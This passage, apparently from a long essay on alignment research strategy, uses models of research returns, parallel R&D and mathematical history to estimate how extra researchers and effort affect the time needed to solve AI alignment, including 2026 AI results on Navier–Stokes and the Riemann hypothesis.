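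Brooks's law has exceptions. Wikipedia's article *Brooks's law* quotes a 1999 paper by Hsia, Hsu and Kung, which found that newcomers delay a project only when its tasks are sequential enough. The paper also reports earlier advice to add people early when a schedule is slipping, and to add more than seem necessary. For alignment, this supports training researchers well before anyone needs them. It is less encouraging about a late surge, because the newcomers would arrive when experienced researchers had the least time to teach them.

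### Do alignment researchers stack?

Soares's second argument is that, in his experience, alignment researchers who could each lead a research programme don't "stack". By this he means that making a skilled team four times as large doesn't let it finish in about a quarter of the time. The research programmes of Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, did not help each other, and Wentworth's arrival did not speed up either one. Soares says the same of Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy. He guesses that assistants and a few like-minded colleagues might double a leader's speed. He had tried several ways of getting leaders to work in the same direction, and all failed.

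He does not think anyone is doing something wrong. There are very many possible approaches, and few people have an intuition strong enough to guide them along one, so the next such person will probably start somewhere else.

Readers suggested other explanations. One with experience in academia estimated that between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 pairs of competent researchers would share an approach to a new problem and get on well enough to make each other more productive. If so, the lack of a match among the first ten or so leaders is not surprising, and a larger field would contain more matches. Others blamed poor management, or an online culture that rewards original ideas, whereas academic journals make authors build on earlier work. A field can fix both problems. Wentworth later found a colleague who made him about three times as productive, which fits the first explanation, but one good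 match doesn't show that a field can produce them at will.

Soares says that researchers don't stack. In his toy case, every leader's path would succeed, but only after 30 years, so the first solution arrives 30 years after the first leader starts, however many others join.

The toy case assumes that all paths are equally long. If their lengths vary, each additional path raises the chance that at least one is short. One reader proposed that path lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which a path that hasn't yet succeeded is equally likely to succeed in the next year however long people have worked on it. If the average length is 30 years, the first of *n* independent paths succeeds after 30/*n* years on average. Researchers who never cooperate would then finish as quickly as a team whose work added up perfectly.

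That distribution is as extreme as Soares's. It allows a complete solution in the first month, and implies that someone who has worked on theory for 20 years is no closer to success than a beginner. A compromise is to give every path a minimum length. Suppose each takes 20 years plus an exponentially distributed time that averages ten more. The first of *n* paths then succeeds after 20 + 10/*n* years on average.

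| Paths started together | Every path takes exactly 30 years | Exponential, average 30 years | At least 20 years, average 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | 6 | 22 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 21 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 20.1 |

In all three columns, a single researcher needs 30 years on average. The time a hundred researchers need ranges from months to decades, depending entirely on the shortest time in which a path could succeed. Nobody has measured this minimum time for alignment. Soares also suspects that some paths may become visible only after others have failed, in which case researchers could not start them all at once. But each failure newcomers can read about should save them some time in choosing a direction.

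### When simultaneous attempts save time

Economists have studied this choice in industrial and military research, where a manager can try several designs at once or one after another. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, discusses Richard Nelson's example of an air force that wants a new fighter. A prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. It has a 40% chance of showing that the design is good, in which case finishing the fighter takes another 20 months and $50 million. Otherwise, finishing takes another 50 months and $100 million.

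With one prototype, the fighter takes 58 months on average and costs $90 million. With two at once, the chance that both designs are poor falls from 60% to 36%. The average time drops to 50.8 months and the average cost to $88 million, so the second prototype more than pays for itself. In general, *n* simultaneous prototypes give an average time of

40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ months.

The first term is 40 months: 20 months of testing plus the 20 months that even a good design needs. Five prototypes bring the average down to about 42 months, but no number of prototypes can bring it below 40. Parallel attempts reduce the delay from choosing a poor design but don't shorten the serial steps.

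Scherer points out that Nelson left out trying designs one at a time. If the air force builds a second prototype only when the first disappoints, and a third only when the second does, the average cost falls to $80.4 million but the average time rises to 65.7 months. Whether to pay for speed then depends on how much the air force gains from having the fighter sooner.

The same trade-off appears when most attempts fail. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the manager wants a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. That takes about 60 projects, which can all run at once in one period. If they are spread over six periods, the schedule that uses the fewest projects on average starts with 6 and increases to 7, 8, 10, 12 and finally 17, stopping at the first success. It uses about 23 projects and takes about three periods on average. The case for spreading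 projects out is stronger if researchers can learn from each failure, and weaker if those working at the same time can share ideas.

Some attempts may also produce better results than others. Scherer simulates this with a dartboard of 100 payoffs drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few values are far larger than the rest. Over 40 such boards, the average payoff was about $7,000, while the largest payoff on a board averaged about $335,000. Someone who throws at random needs many darts to have a good chance of hitting the best squares. Of the numbers of throws Scherer tried, 50 gave the highest average profit when each throw cost $6,000. If ideas about alignment vary this much in value, adding researchers keeps improving the best idea anyone has, even if none of them helps another, but it does not shorten the time needed to develop that idea.

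Scherer notes that extra attempts add less when they resemble one another, because more of them cover the same possibilities. This makes the failure to stack that worries Soares partly an advantage, since researchers who each start somewhere new explore more possibilities.

The air force learns after 20 months which fighter design is good, but no comparable test exists for approaches to aligning superintelligence, so researchers may not know which path to put more people on, or even which has succeeded. Unlike fighter design, alignment may also have a deadline. If a path takes 25 years and AGI is 26 years away, any path that is going to work must start within the next year, and there is no time to try a second after the first fails. Long serial paths therefore strengthen the case for starting many at once, even though this shortens none of them.

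## How much does extra effort help when nobody knows how hard the problem is?

In Scherer's fighter example, the air force knows the odds that a prototype will show a good design, but nobody knows such odds for alignment. Even Dearnaley's total of about 100,000 researcher-years is based on a gut feeling.

In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to value extra work on problems of unknown difficulty. His examples included building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics, and writing a concrete description of human values, which some approaches to alignment would require. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but it isn't this kind of problem because people can estimate the cost fairly well.

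### From ignorance to a formula

Cotton-Barratt gives each problem a difficulty, *D*, the total effort needed to solve it, and assumes that any less achieves nothing. Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of *D* has little reason to think it is more likely to be between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years than between 10,000 and 100,000. He suggests a rough test for this kind of ignorance, which is that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing *D*.

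Such a person's beliefs, drawn on a logarithmic scale, would probably form a broad, smooth hump. Cotton-Barratt replaces the hump with a flat box that runs from the lowest plausible difficulty, *x*, to the highest, *y*. This is a log-uniform distribution, in which every doubling of difficulty within the box is equally likely to contain the answer. The chance that a total effort of *z* is enough is the share of the box that *z* has covered:

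chance of success by *z* = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

Doubling *z* adds ln 2 to the numerator. Returns to total effort are therefore logarithmic, meaning each doubling adds the same amount, ln 2 / ln(*y*/*x*), to the chance of success.

Suppose alignment takes somewhere between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years. This range is only an illustration, but it includes all the totals that Dearnaley's figures imply. Suppose also that each of the four tenfold ranges within it has a 25% chance of containing the true figure, which passes the 30% test. The full range spans about 13.3 doublings, so each doubling of effort adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of solving alignment. Increasing the total from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years therefore adds about 7.5 points, but once the total is 100,000, another 1,000 adds only about 0.1.

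Failure also raises the chance that the next doubling of effort will succeed. If 5,000 researcher-years have not solved the problem, its difficulty must be higher than that, and only 11 doublings remain in the assumed range. The next doubling then has about a 9% chance of success.

| Total effort so far, in researcher-years | Chance of success by then, judged at the outset | Chance that the next doubling succeeds, if nothing has worked yet |
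|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 7.5% |
| 5,000 | 17% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 75% | 30% |

The last column rises because the box has a fixed upper limit, which gets closer with every failure. Few people could be sure of that limit, so the bottom rows are not very reliable.

Further up the table, the estimated chance that the next doubling of total effort solves alignment varies surprisingly little. It is between 9% and 12% across Dearnaley's range for past work on AI safety, 3,600 to 27,000 researcher-years. With his middle figure of 10,000, the chance rises from 10% to 15% if the upper limit on the effort needed is lowered to 1 million researcher-years, and falls to 6% if the limit is raised to 1 billion, so a thousandfold difference in the limit changes the chance by a factor of two and a half.

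### The Pareto version

Someone even more ignorant might have no highest plausible value in mind. Cotton-Barratt reasons that this person's beliefs should have no built-in scale, which requires a power law. After an effort of *z* without success, the beliefs follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the problem needs more than some larger total *t* is

(*z*/*t*)ᵃ.

If *t* = 2*z*, the next doubling fails with probability 2⁻ᵃ, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵃ. This probability does not depend on *z*, so it stays the same however many doublings have already failed.

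The parameter *a* describes how quickly very high difficulties become unlikely. If *a* is 1, the next doubling of effort has a 50% chance of solving the problem, and a thousandfold increase would almost certainly be enough. If *a* is 0.1, the next doubling has a 7% chance, and even a thousandfold increase would fail half the time.

Cotton-Barratt saw no way to work out *a* from first principles and suggested estimating it from a broad class of problems that people have solved. This would probably overestimate *a*, because solved problems are easier on average than unsolved ones. He thought the top of a box might be easier to judge. For small additions of effort, the two models agree when *a* = 1/ln(*y*/*z*), which makes *a* about 0.13 in the example after 5,000 researcher-years.

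The Pareto model also implies that the problem is certainly solvable and that a solution could come at any minute. To account for doubt that alignment is possible, the result can be multiplied by the probability that it is. If that probability is 80%, a 10% chance of success in the next doubling becomes 8%. The implication that success could come at any minute is harder to correct for, because researchers can often tell that they are not about to finish, even when they have no idea how much work remains.

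Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had earlier used the distribution to forecast when people will know how much more progress AGI needs, rather than when AGI will arrive. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, they concluded that people using this distribution should put more weight on short-term strategies than they would with a normal distribution that has the same median.

Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built a third model to forecast AGI. His *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* treats each 1% increase in total AI researcher-years as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of producing AGI. Each failure is evidence that this chance is low, so it lowers the estimated chance that the next trial will succeed. After a long run of failure, the estimated chance that the next doubling of effort will succeed is higher in the box model, unchanged in the Pareto model and lower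 in Davidson's. He found that his results depended most on the chance of success he assumed for the first trial, which was also the hardest input to estimate.

### One problem or a whole field

These are all models of what people should believe beforehand. In practice, a single problem would remain unsolved until effort reached *D*, and would then be completely solved. Cotton-Barratt argued in a later post that a field with many separate problems could have logarithmic returns in practice too, and called this the law of logarithmic returns.

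Suppose a field has ten problems that take about 10 researcher-years each, ten that take 100 and ten that take 1,000, all equally valuable. Researchers who start with the easiest spend 100 researcher-years on the first ten, 1,000 on the next ten and 10,000 on the last ten. Each tenfold increase in effort solves another ten problems. The argument holds only if harder problems are not systematically more valuable and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest.

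Returns to effort can be roughly logarithmic even if researchers don't know which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt simulated a field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, in which people divided their effort equally among all the unsolved ones. Under logarithmic returns, doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units should halve the value of an extra unit. In the simulation, that value fell by a factor of only 1.4, because people could concentrate on the few problems left. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He doubts that running out of problems matters much in practice, since fields usually find new questions as they solve old ones.

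Evidence from real fields supports diminishing returns in general. An OECD review of research on computer chips, agriculture, health and productivity found that constant research effort does not produce constant percentage improvements. The logarithmic law predicts this if each doubling of total effort brings the same percentage improvement, because each doubling takes a workforce of fixed size longer than the last. But other kinds of diminishing returns would also produce a slowdown, so the evidence doesn't show that returns are logarithmic.

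Mathematics is a closer match. Mathematicians seem to prove a roughly constant share of open conjectures each year, and the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially. Total effort that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals, so a conjecture with a constant chance of being proved each year also has a constant chance of being proved each time total effort doubles, as in the Pareto model.

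Nobody has comparable data for alignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes returns to frontier AI research as difficult to estimate, and the evidence on software in general as inconclusive. Gan (2026) observes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger.

It is also unclear whether alignment is one problem or many. Leike describes developers finding and reducing the faults that come with each model, which resembles work on separate problems. Wentworth is searching for a missing piece of theory, which is much more like a single problem, and the years he has spent without finding it are little guide to how close he is.

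### What follows for a small field

Under logarithmic returns, the value of one more researcher-year is roughly proportional to 1/*z*, so it is highest when little work has been done. In the example, one more researcher-year has about a 1 in 69,000 chance of being enough after 10,000 without success, and about a 1 in 2.3 million chance after a million without success.

A field's chance of success grows more slowly than its number of researchers. Suppose 1,000 people work for ten years on a problem that has already taken 10,000 researcher-years. They double the total and have a 10% chance of success. With ten times as many people, the total would reach 110,000 researcher-years, which is about three and a half doublings, and the chance of success would be 35%, about three and a half times as high.

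For the same reason, dividing a field's chance of success by its headcount overstates what one more person adds. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* thought that 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would. In the example, 500 people would have a 6% chance over the ten years, and 1,000 would have a 10% chance.

If total research effort grows by 25% a year, it takes about 31 years to go from 10,000 researcher-years to 10 million. Estimated at the start, the chance of solving the problem is the same in each of those years, a little over 3%. If the field stayed the same size instead, that chance would fall from year to year.

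### How much can tractability vary?

Cotton-Barratt writes the value of extra work on a problem as *kB*/*z*, where *B* is the benefit of solving it, *z* is the effort so far and *k* is its tractability. In the box model, *k* equals *p*/ln(*y*/*z*), where *p* is the chance of success by the time effort reaches *y*. Because of the logarithm, even large differences in assumed difficulty change the estimate fairly little. He estimated that research on nuclear fusion would return $22 for every dollar spent, assuming a 50% chance of success by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. If the same chance required spending to grow ten-thousandfold, the return would still be about $11.

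Some people who compare charitable causes go further and argue that most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. They assume that doubling the effort on a typical problem has a 10% chance of solving it. If a problem were ten times more tractable, one doubling would almost certainly solve it, and such problems are rare. If it were ten times less tractable, ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, would give a 10% chance of solving it. They think a thousandfold increase would do better than that on nearly any solvable problem.

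The argument assumes logarithmic returns, so it can't be evidence for them. Its defenders also make exceptions for problems that may be impossible and for those that nobody knows how to attack, such as teleportation. The second exception matters here because someone who thinks researchers have no promising approach to the core of alignment can accept the argument and still deny that it applies to alignment. But if alignment is possible and could be anywhere from easy to extremely hard, pessimism about its difficulty is by itself a weak reason to think that extra work is worthless.

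### Where the model breaks down

The case for logarithmic returns depends on almost complete ignorance of how hard a problem is, but people usually know something about its structure. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, yet going from $1 million to $2 million would not have got one to billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have made the difference. If a task includes 1,000 researcher-years of unavoidable routine work, doubling effort does not raise the chance of success until the total passes 1,000, even if the rest of the task is very uncertain. Cotton-Barratt also describes the reverse case, in which a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 researcher-years, so the chance of success jumps when effort reaches that figure.

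Returns also change if success requires several things at once. Suppose alignment consists of three independent problems, each with a difficulty spread evenly on a log scale from 1,000 to 10 million researcher-years, and each gets the same effort. After 10,000 researcher-years on each, each problem has a 25% chance of being solved, but the chance that all three are solved is only 1.6%. That chance rises to 12.5% at 100,000 researcher-years each and 42% at 1 million. Each tenfold increase therefore adds more than the one before: about 2, 11, 30 and 58 percentage points. Davidson's AGI model likewise gives lower chances in the early decades when it requires several goals to be met.

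This is a particular problem for the field-level law, which adds up the value of each solution. If solving some parts of alignment protects nobody until the last part is solved, the earlier solutions have no value to add until then. One part may also contain nearly all the difficulty, and solving the others would then make the field look much closer to success than it was.

The model does not account for calendar time. If Soares is right that some of the work takes decades however many people join, extra effort cannot bring success before that work is finished. Doubling effort by hiring twice as many people may be worth much less than doubling it by working twice as long.

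Extra research effort helps only if it is relevant to the problem. Suppose 1,000 of the first 10,000 researcher-years were relevant to aligning superintelligence, but only 100 of the next 10,000 are. Total effort has then doubled, while relevant effort has risen from 1,000 to 1,100, about a seventh of a doubling on a log scale. For someone who shares Wentworth's low opinion of most alignment research, making the next 10,000 researcher-years more relevant would matter more than adding another 10,000 like them.

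### The case for better than logarithmic returns

The three-problem example shows how each tenfold increase in effort can be worth more than the one before. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, build this into their model by assuming that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while people are badly prepared, then steeply, and then slowly again. They started with a budget of $4 billion for research and for influence over AI developers, and tried other amounts:

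| Starting budget | Chance of success in the model |
|---|---|
| $40 million | 4% |
| $400 million | 9% |
| $4 billion | 32% |
| $40 billion | 67% |

Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase would add the same amount, but here the three increases add about 5, 23 and 35 percentage points. This follows largely from the curve that Cook and Corlouer chose, so it illustrates better-than-logarithmic returns but isn't evidence for them. Each extra dollar still adds less as the budget grows, with the first increase adding about 1.3 points per extra $100 million, the second about 0.6 and the last about 0.1. As in Cotton-Barratt's model, extra money is therefore worth most to a small field, but its value falls more slowly here.

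The economist Charles Jones uses a more optimistic formula in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He assumes that spending can remove part of the risk, and that each equal amount spent removes the same fraction of what remains of that part. In his baseline case, spending one year's GDP would halve it, and spending the same sum again would halve what was left. In the Pareto model with *a* at 0.1, by contrast, halving the chance of failure again takes a thousand times as much total effort. Jones had no measurement of how effective the spending would be, and tried values from 0% to 99% for the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate.

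In the models in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), each doubling of safety effort cuts the monthly danger by roughly the same fraction, much as in the Pareto model. A fixed amount of new safety knowledge halves the danger, but the speed of learning depends on the share of a laboratory's computing power that goes to safety, not on the amount. With total computing power doubling every six months, the laboratory has to keep doubling its safety effort just to learn at a steady rate.

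Another argument is that extra effort may not have diminishing returns. If humanity faces a 0.2% risk of extinction every year, it can expect to last about 500 years. Halving the risk adds 500 years, and halving it again adds 1,000. If each halving takes a doubling of effort, the benefit grows in proportion to the effort. This argument applies to a danger that recurs every year and that people have to keep suppressing, but not to alignment if people either solve it or fail to solve it before the first superintelligence.

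### When is the work worth most?

A researcher-year may also be worth more at one time than at another. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gave one reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. Someone who works on a distant danger may choose the wrong part of it, do work that others would have done anyway, or do work that would be easier later with better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

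Other kinds of work are worth more if they come early. A change of direction helps more the sooner it happens, and training is useful for the rest of a career. Ord thought an early hour of recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Overall, he found it plausible that work on growth or on finding a better direction was worth ten times as much as ordinary work.

He also listed work that has to happen in a long sequence, but he was least certain of this consideration. The business examples he knew of needed a head start of a couple of years at most, far less than the 25 years in Soares's model.

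Surveys at the time gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for human-level AI, so Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. He recommended concentrating on direction, skills and growth for a decade, then doing more direct research. That decade ended in 2024, so by his schedule direct research should now get a larger share of the effort. Anyone who expects AGI within a few years has even less reason to delay direct research.

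Cotton-Barratt replied that people in 2014 had a special responsibility for the possibility that AI would come early, because anyone later would be too late to work on it. In Cotton-Barratt (2015), *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total work people will do before they need the solution. That total is smaller if AI comes soon, so each contribution is worth more.

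He asked colleagues to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely, that work aimed at it would be 1.5 times as relevant, and that the later problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so extra work on the early case was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one. When he instead assumed that work attracts more work in proportion, work on the later case was about one and a half times as valuable. Individual guesses for the factor of ten ranged from 1.4 to 30, enough to reverse the result, and he warned that much also depended on assuming logarithmic returns.

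Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve also usually supports acting early. They recommended that funders spend between 5% and 35% of their money each year, when the actual rate was at most 3%. The highest rate was for a world where alignment is hard and AGI is likely to arrive around 2030. They found an exception when the chance of success is low and the steep part of the curve is decades of preparation away. It can then be better to save money for the less likely case in which AGI comes late, provided that other catastrophes are unlikely in the meantime and that influence over AI developers does not become too expensive or matter too much.

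## How long have other hard problems taken?

Forecasters who cannot measure the difficulty of alignment directly can look at how long similar problems took to solve. They choose a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, use the spread of times in it as a first estimate, and then adjust for whatever is unusual about the new case. A builder who has finished twenty houses can predict quite well this way how long the next one will take. But nobody has ever aligned a superintelligence, so forecasters have to decide which other problems count as similar, and their choice can determine the estimate.

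The time taken to develop the steam engine, one of the marks on Olah's scale of difficulty, can be measured in at least three ways. Savery's pump of 1698 filled a vessel with steam and then cooled it, creating a partial vacuum that drew water out of a well. It worked poorly, and *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* recounts that Savery eventually gave up on improving it and that later inventors made the design practical. Cugnot's steam vehicle came 71 years after the pump but took only four years to develop. Dearnaley, who counts the work of making boilers safe, gets two centuries.

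The 71 years run from the first work on a steam pump to the completion of a steam vehicle, and inventors spent most of that time making the pump practical. The four-year figure is the better guide if alignment researchers already have their equivalent of a practical pump, and the 71-year figure is better if they only have the equivalent of Savery's. The history of steam power does not show which is true.

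### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics has better records, because we usually know when a conjecture was posed and when it was settled. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by Bergal for the research group AI Impacts, used conjectures that Wikipedia mentioned in 2014 and updated their status in 2020.

Bergal used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Averaging the solving times of only the solved conjectures would give too low a figure, because it would leave out the ones that have lasted longest. For each age, the estimator takes the conjectures that were still open and finds the share that mathematicians solved at that age. A conjecture that is 40 years old and still open is counted for those 40 years but not at later ages.

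An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the results closely. On this curve, half of all conjectures stay open for more than 117 years, and an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in any given year, however old it is. If alignment followed the same curve, the chance of solving it would be about 6% in the next ten years and 26% in the next fifty.

The sample has selection problems that push the estimated half-life in different directions. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the estimate too short. Especially hard conjectures may also become better known, which would make it too long. Questions answered within a month rarely become famous conjectures. The last hundred years of the curve depend on few cases. Bergal suggests using the data as a starting point for theoretical problems in AI only to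 the extent that these resemble mathematical ones.

The curve also counts years in which nobody was working on a conjecture. If mathematicians seriously worked on a typical conjecture for only a tenth of the time it stood open, the half-life would be about 12 years of active work, and ten years of steady work would have a 45% chance of success instead of 6%. The true share of idle years is unknown and probably varies widely between conjectures. Since alignment now has full-time researchers, the 6% figure is likely too pessimistic for alignment, if the comparison with mathematics holds at all.

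### Two famous problems in three months

In 2026, AI made it faster to settle mathematical conjectures. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smoothly moving fluid could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents found that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

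OpenAI started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. It put agents to work on all the unsolved ones and on some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle one of the easier questions, a version of the Navier–Stokes problem for a fluid without friction or an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them this solution, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had the answer 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

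If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours in total. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 440 years of work for one person, although an agent may get more or less done in an hour than a mathematician. The agents therefore saved far more calendar time than effort. Some steps still had to follow others, since the easier solution came first, but each took hours or days.

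The 88 hours also leave out the human work that came before. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, most people in the area had used computer simulations to look for infinite speeds. Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a different approach in a 2021 doctoral thesis and, with Diego Córdoba, had applied it to frictionless fluids by 2023. Scientific American explains that their method used the outside force, which most experts left out when they wrote down the problem. In 2026, the approach that answered this roughly 90-year-old question was only about five years old.

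Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had also spent about a year on this approach with AI models, and progress was slow for most of that time. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about where a particular function equals zero. These points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November,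 Alpöge released a proof made with Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites reporting that the proof took months of repeated work under expert guidance and drew on most of the number theory of the past fifty years.

On the AI Impacts curve, each of the six Millennium problems open at the start of September had about a 0.15% chance of being solved within three months. If those chances were independent, the probability of at least two being solved in that time would be about 1 in 30,000. The two solutions were not independent, because better AI helped with both. The 117-year half-life therefore reflects how much skilled work people could put into conjectures before 2020, and it could change as soon as that amount changed.

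### What a computer can check

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. It was confirmed in a day, far less time than anyone would need to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. Number theorists had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several separate programs confirmed that the proof was valid. One of these programs checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

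When checking is this easy, wrong attempts waste little more than computing time, and people don't have to trust or understand whoever produced the right one. This also speeds up long, tedious tasks. In 2024, a group of mathematicians began translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which they expected to take years. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude did it in 11 days.

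These successes are subject to survivorship bias too. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described AI's results that spring as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". OpenAI moved its agents to the prize problem that looked most promising, so 88 hours is the time to a first success among several problems, not the typical time to solve one. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence, as Yudkowsky argued in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People had named it for decades as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody could have picked it afterwards for being easy.

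Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, leaves open the possibility that this ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Even if Yudkowsky is right, the results are good news only for the parts of alignment that someone can definitely test. If researchers could write down a theorem whose proof would make superintelligence safe, it would now be hard to defend a forecast that the proof will take decades. No one has written such a theorem, and a computer cannot check whether a formal statement captures what people meant by it.

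The results also weaken Soares's case for serial time, which relies on examples from mathematics and physics. Tao had said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Soares expects that sort of work to take decades. But mathematicians have not yet worked out what new ideas the proof contains, and the main new idea behind the Navier–Stokes result came from people. The results show that AI can greatly shorten the search for a proof. It is less clear how much it can shorten the search for the right question, which is where Soares and Wentworth think alignment is stuck.

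### Do new fields need 30 to 40 years?

A reader of Soares's argument about stacking proposed that major new fields usually take at least 30 to 40 years to mature. In this account, the founders' ideas attract talented young people, who spend their early careers adding details. It takes another 20 to 30 years for a younger generation to criticise those ideas seriously and find common ground between rival schools. The reader estimated that alignment was 10 to 15 years old and concluded that it needed at least another 25 to 35 years, although subtracting its age from 30 to 40 years gives 15 to 30.

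The reader named no fields and gave no dates, so the claim is an impression, though it came from someone who had watched several fields develop. Another reader gave the example of quantum physics, where many professors still avoid asking what the theory means and younger physicists are more willing to ask. Quantum physics is about a century old, so by this measure it has taken far longer than 40 years to mature. If maturity instead means sharing a working theory that makes accurate predictions, physicists had reached it by the 1930s.

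Molecular biology developed faster than the claim allows. Francis Crick and James Watson published the structure of DNA in 1953, and biologists had worked out the genetic code by 1966, 13 years later and 28 years after the field got its name. Work on Navier–Stokes also changed direction quickly. The simulation approach became popular after a result in 2013, and Martínez-Zoroa's thesis departed from it eight years later. That change happened within an old and well-organised field, so it is only a weak test of how new fields behave.

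These comparisons are also subject to survivorship bias. Historians write about the fields that matured, so the average time those fields took is little help in estimating the chance that a young field will mature at all.

A bigger difficulty is that a field can mature centuries before or after its main problem is solved. Steam engines pumped water out of mines long before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics. Number theory has been a mature field for generations, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open. So even if alignment needs 30 to 40 years to settle on shared questions and methods, developers might find a working solution earlier, or still lack one afterwards. The claim is most useful as a warning to anyone whose plan counts on human researchers agreeing on a new theory within a few years, as Wentworth's first plan did.

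### Proving a property and securing a system

Computer security includes one problem that people can finish and another that they never have. The first is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some stated property. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, one person verifies about 435 lines a year, which is why hardly anyone verified ordinary software.

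Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) had expected AI to be good at this because a model can write nonsense without doing harm, since the proof checker will reject it and make the model try again. AI later did well in mathematics for much the same reason.

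The 123 proofs do not amount to 123 times the work on seL4, because they guarantee less. The seL4 team proved that its code did everything the specification required. Claude's proofs cover 239 specified entry points into the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they establish that a program will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 MB in a model of one type of computer. That guarantee is still useful, and the speed at which AI can now produce such proofs is new.

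Securing a whole system against attackers requires more than a proof about one part of it. An attacker who cannot crash a library with a 60 MB file can try a larger file or attack a part of the program that the proof does not cover. Attackers can also look for anything else the defenders missed, such as hardware flaws or employees who give away passwords. Nobody can list all of these weaknesses in advance, so nobody can state the property that a complete proof would need to establish.

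In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois, a formal verification company, hopes that cheap proofs will end the race to patch one vulnerability after another. Galois has an interest in this view, but proofs can remove whole categories of bugs. Removing them makes attacks harder and more expensive, but it doesn't finish the defenders' work. Every case in this class is still open, so Bergal's method has no half-life to estimate. People use computers anyway because most attacks do limited damage and defenders can repair it.

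### Which features does alignment share?

The table compares these classes with alignment at two of its possible end points. The answers for alignment are judgements, and they are least certain in the last row.

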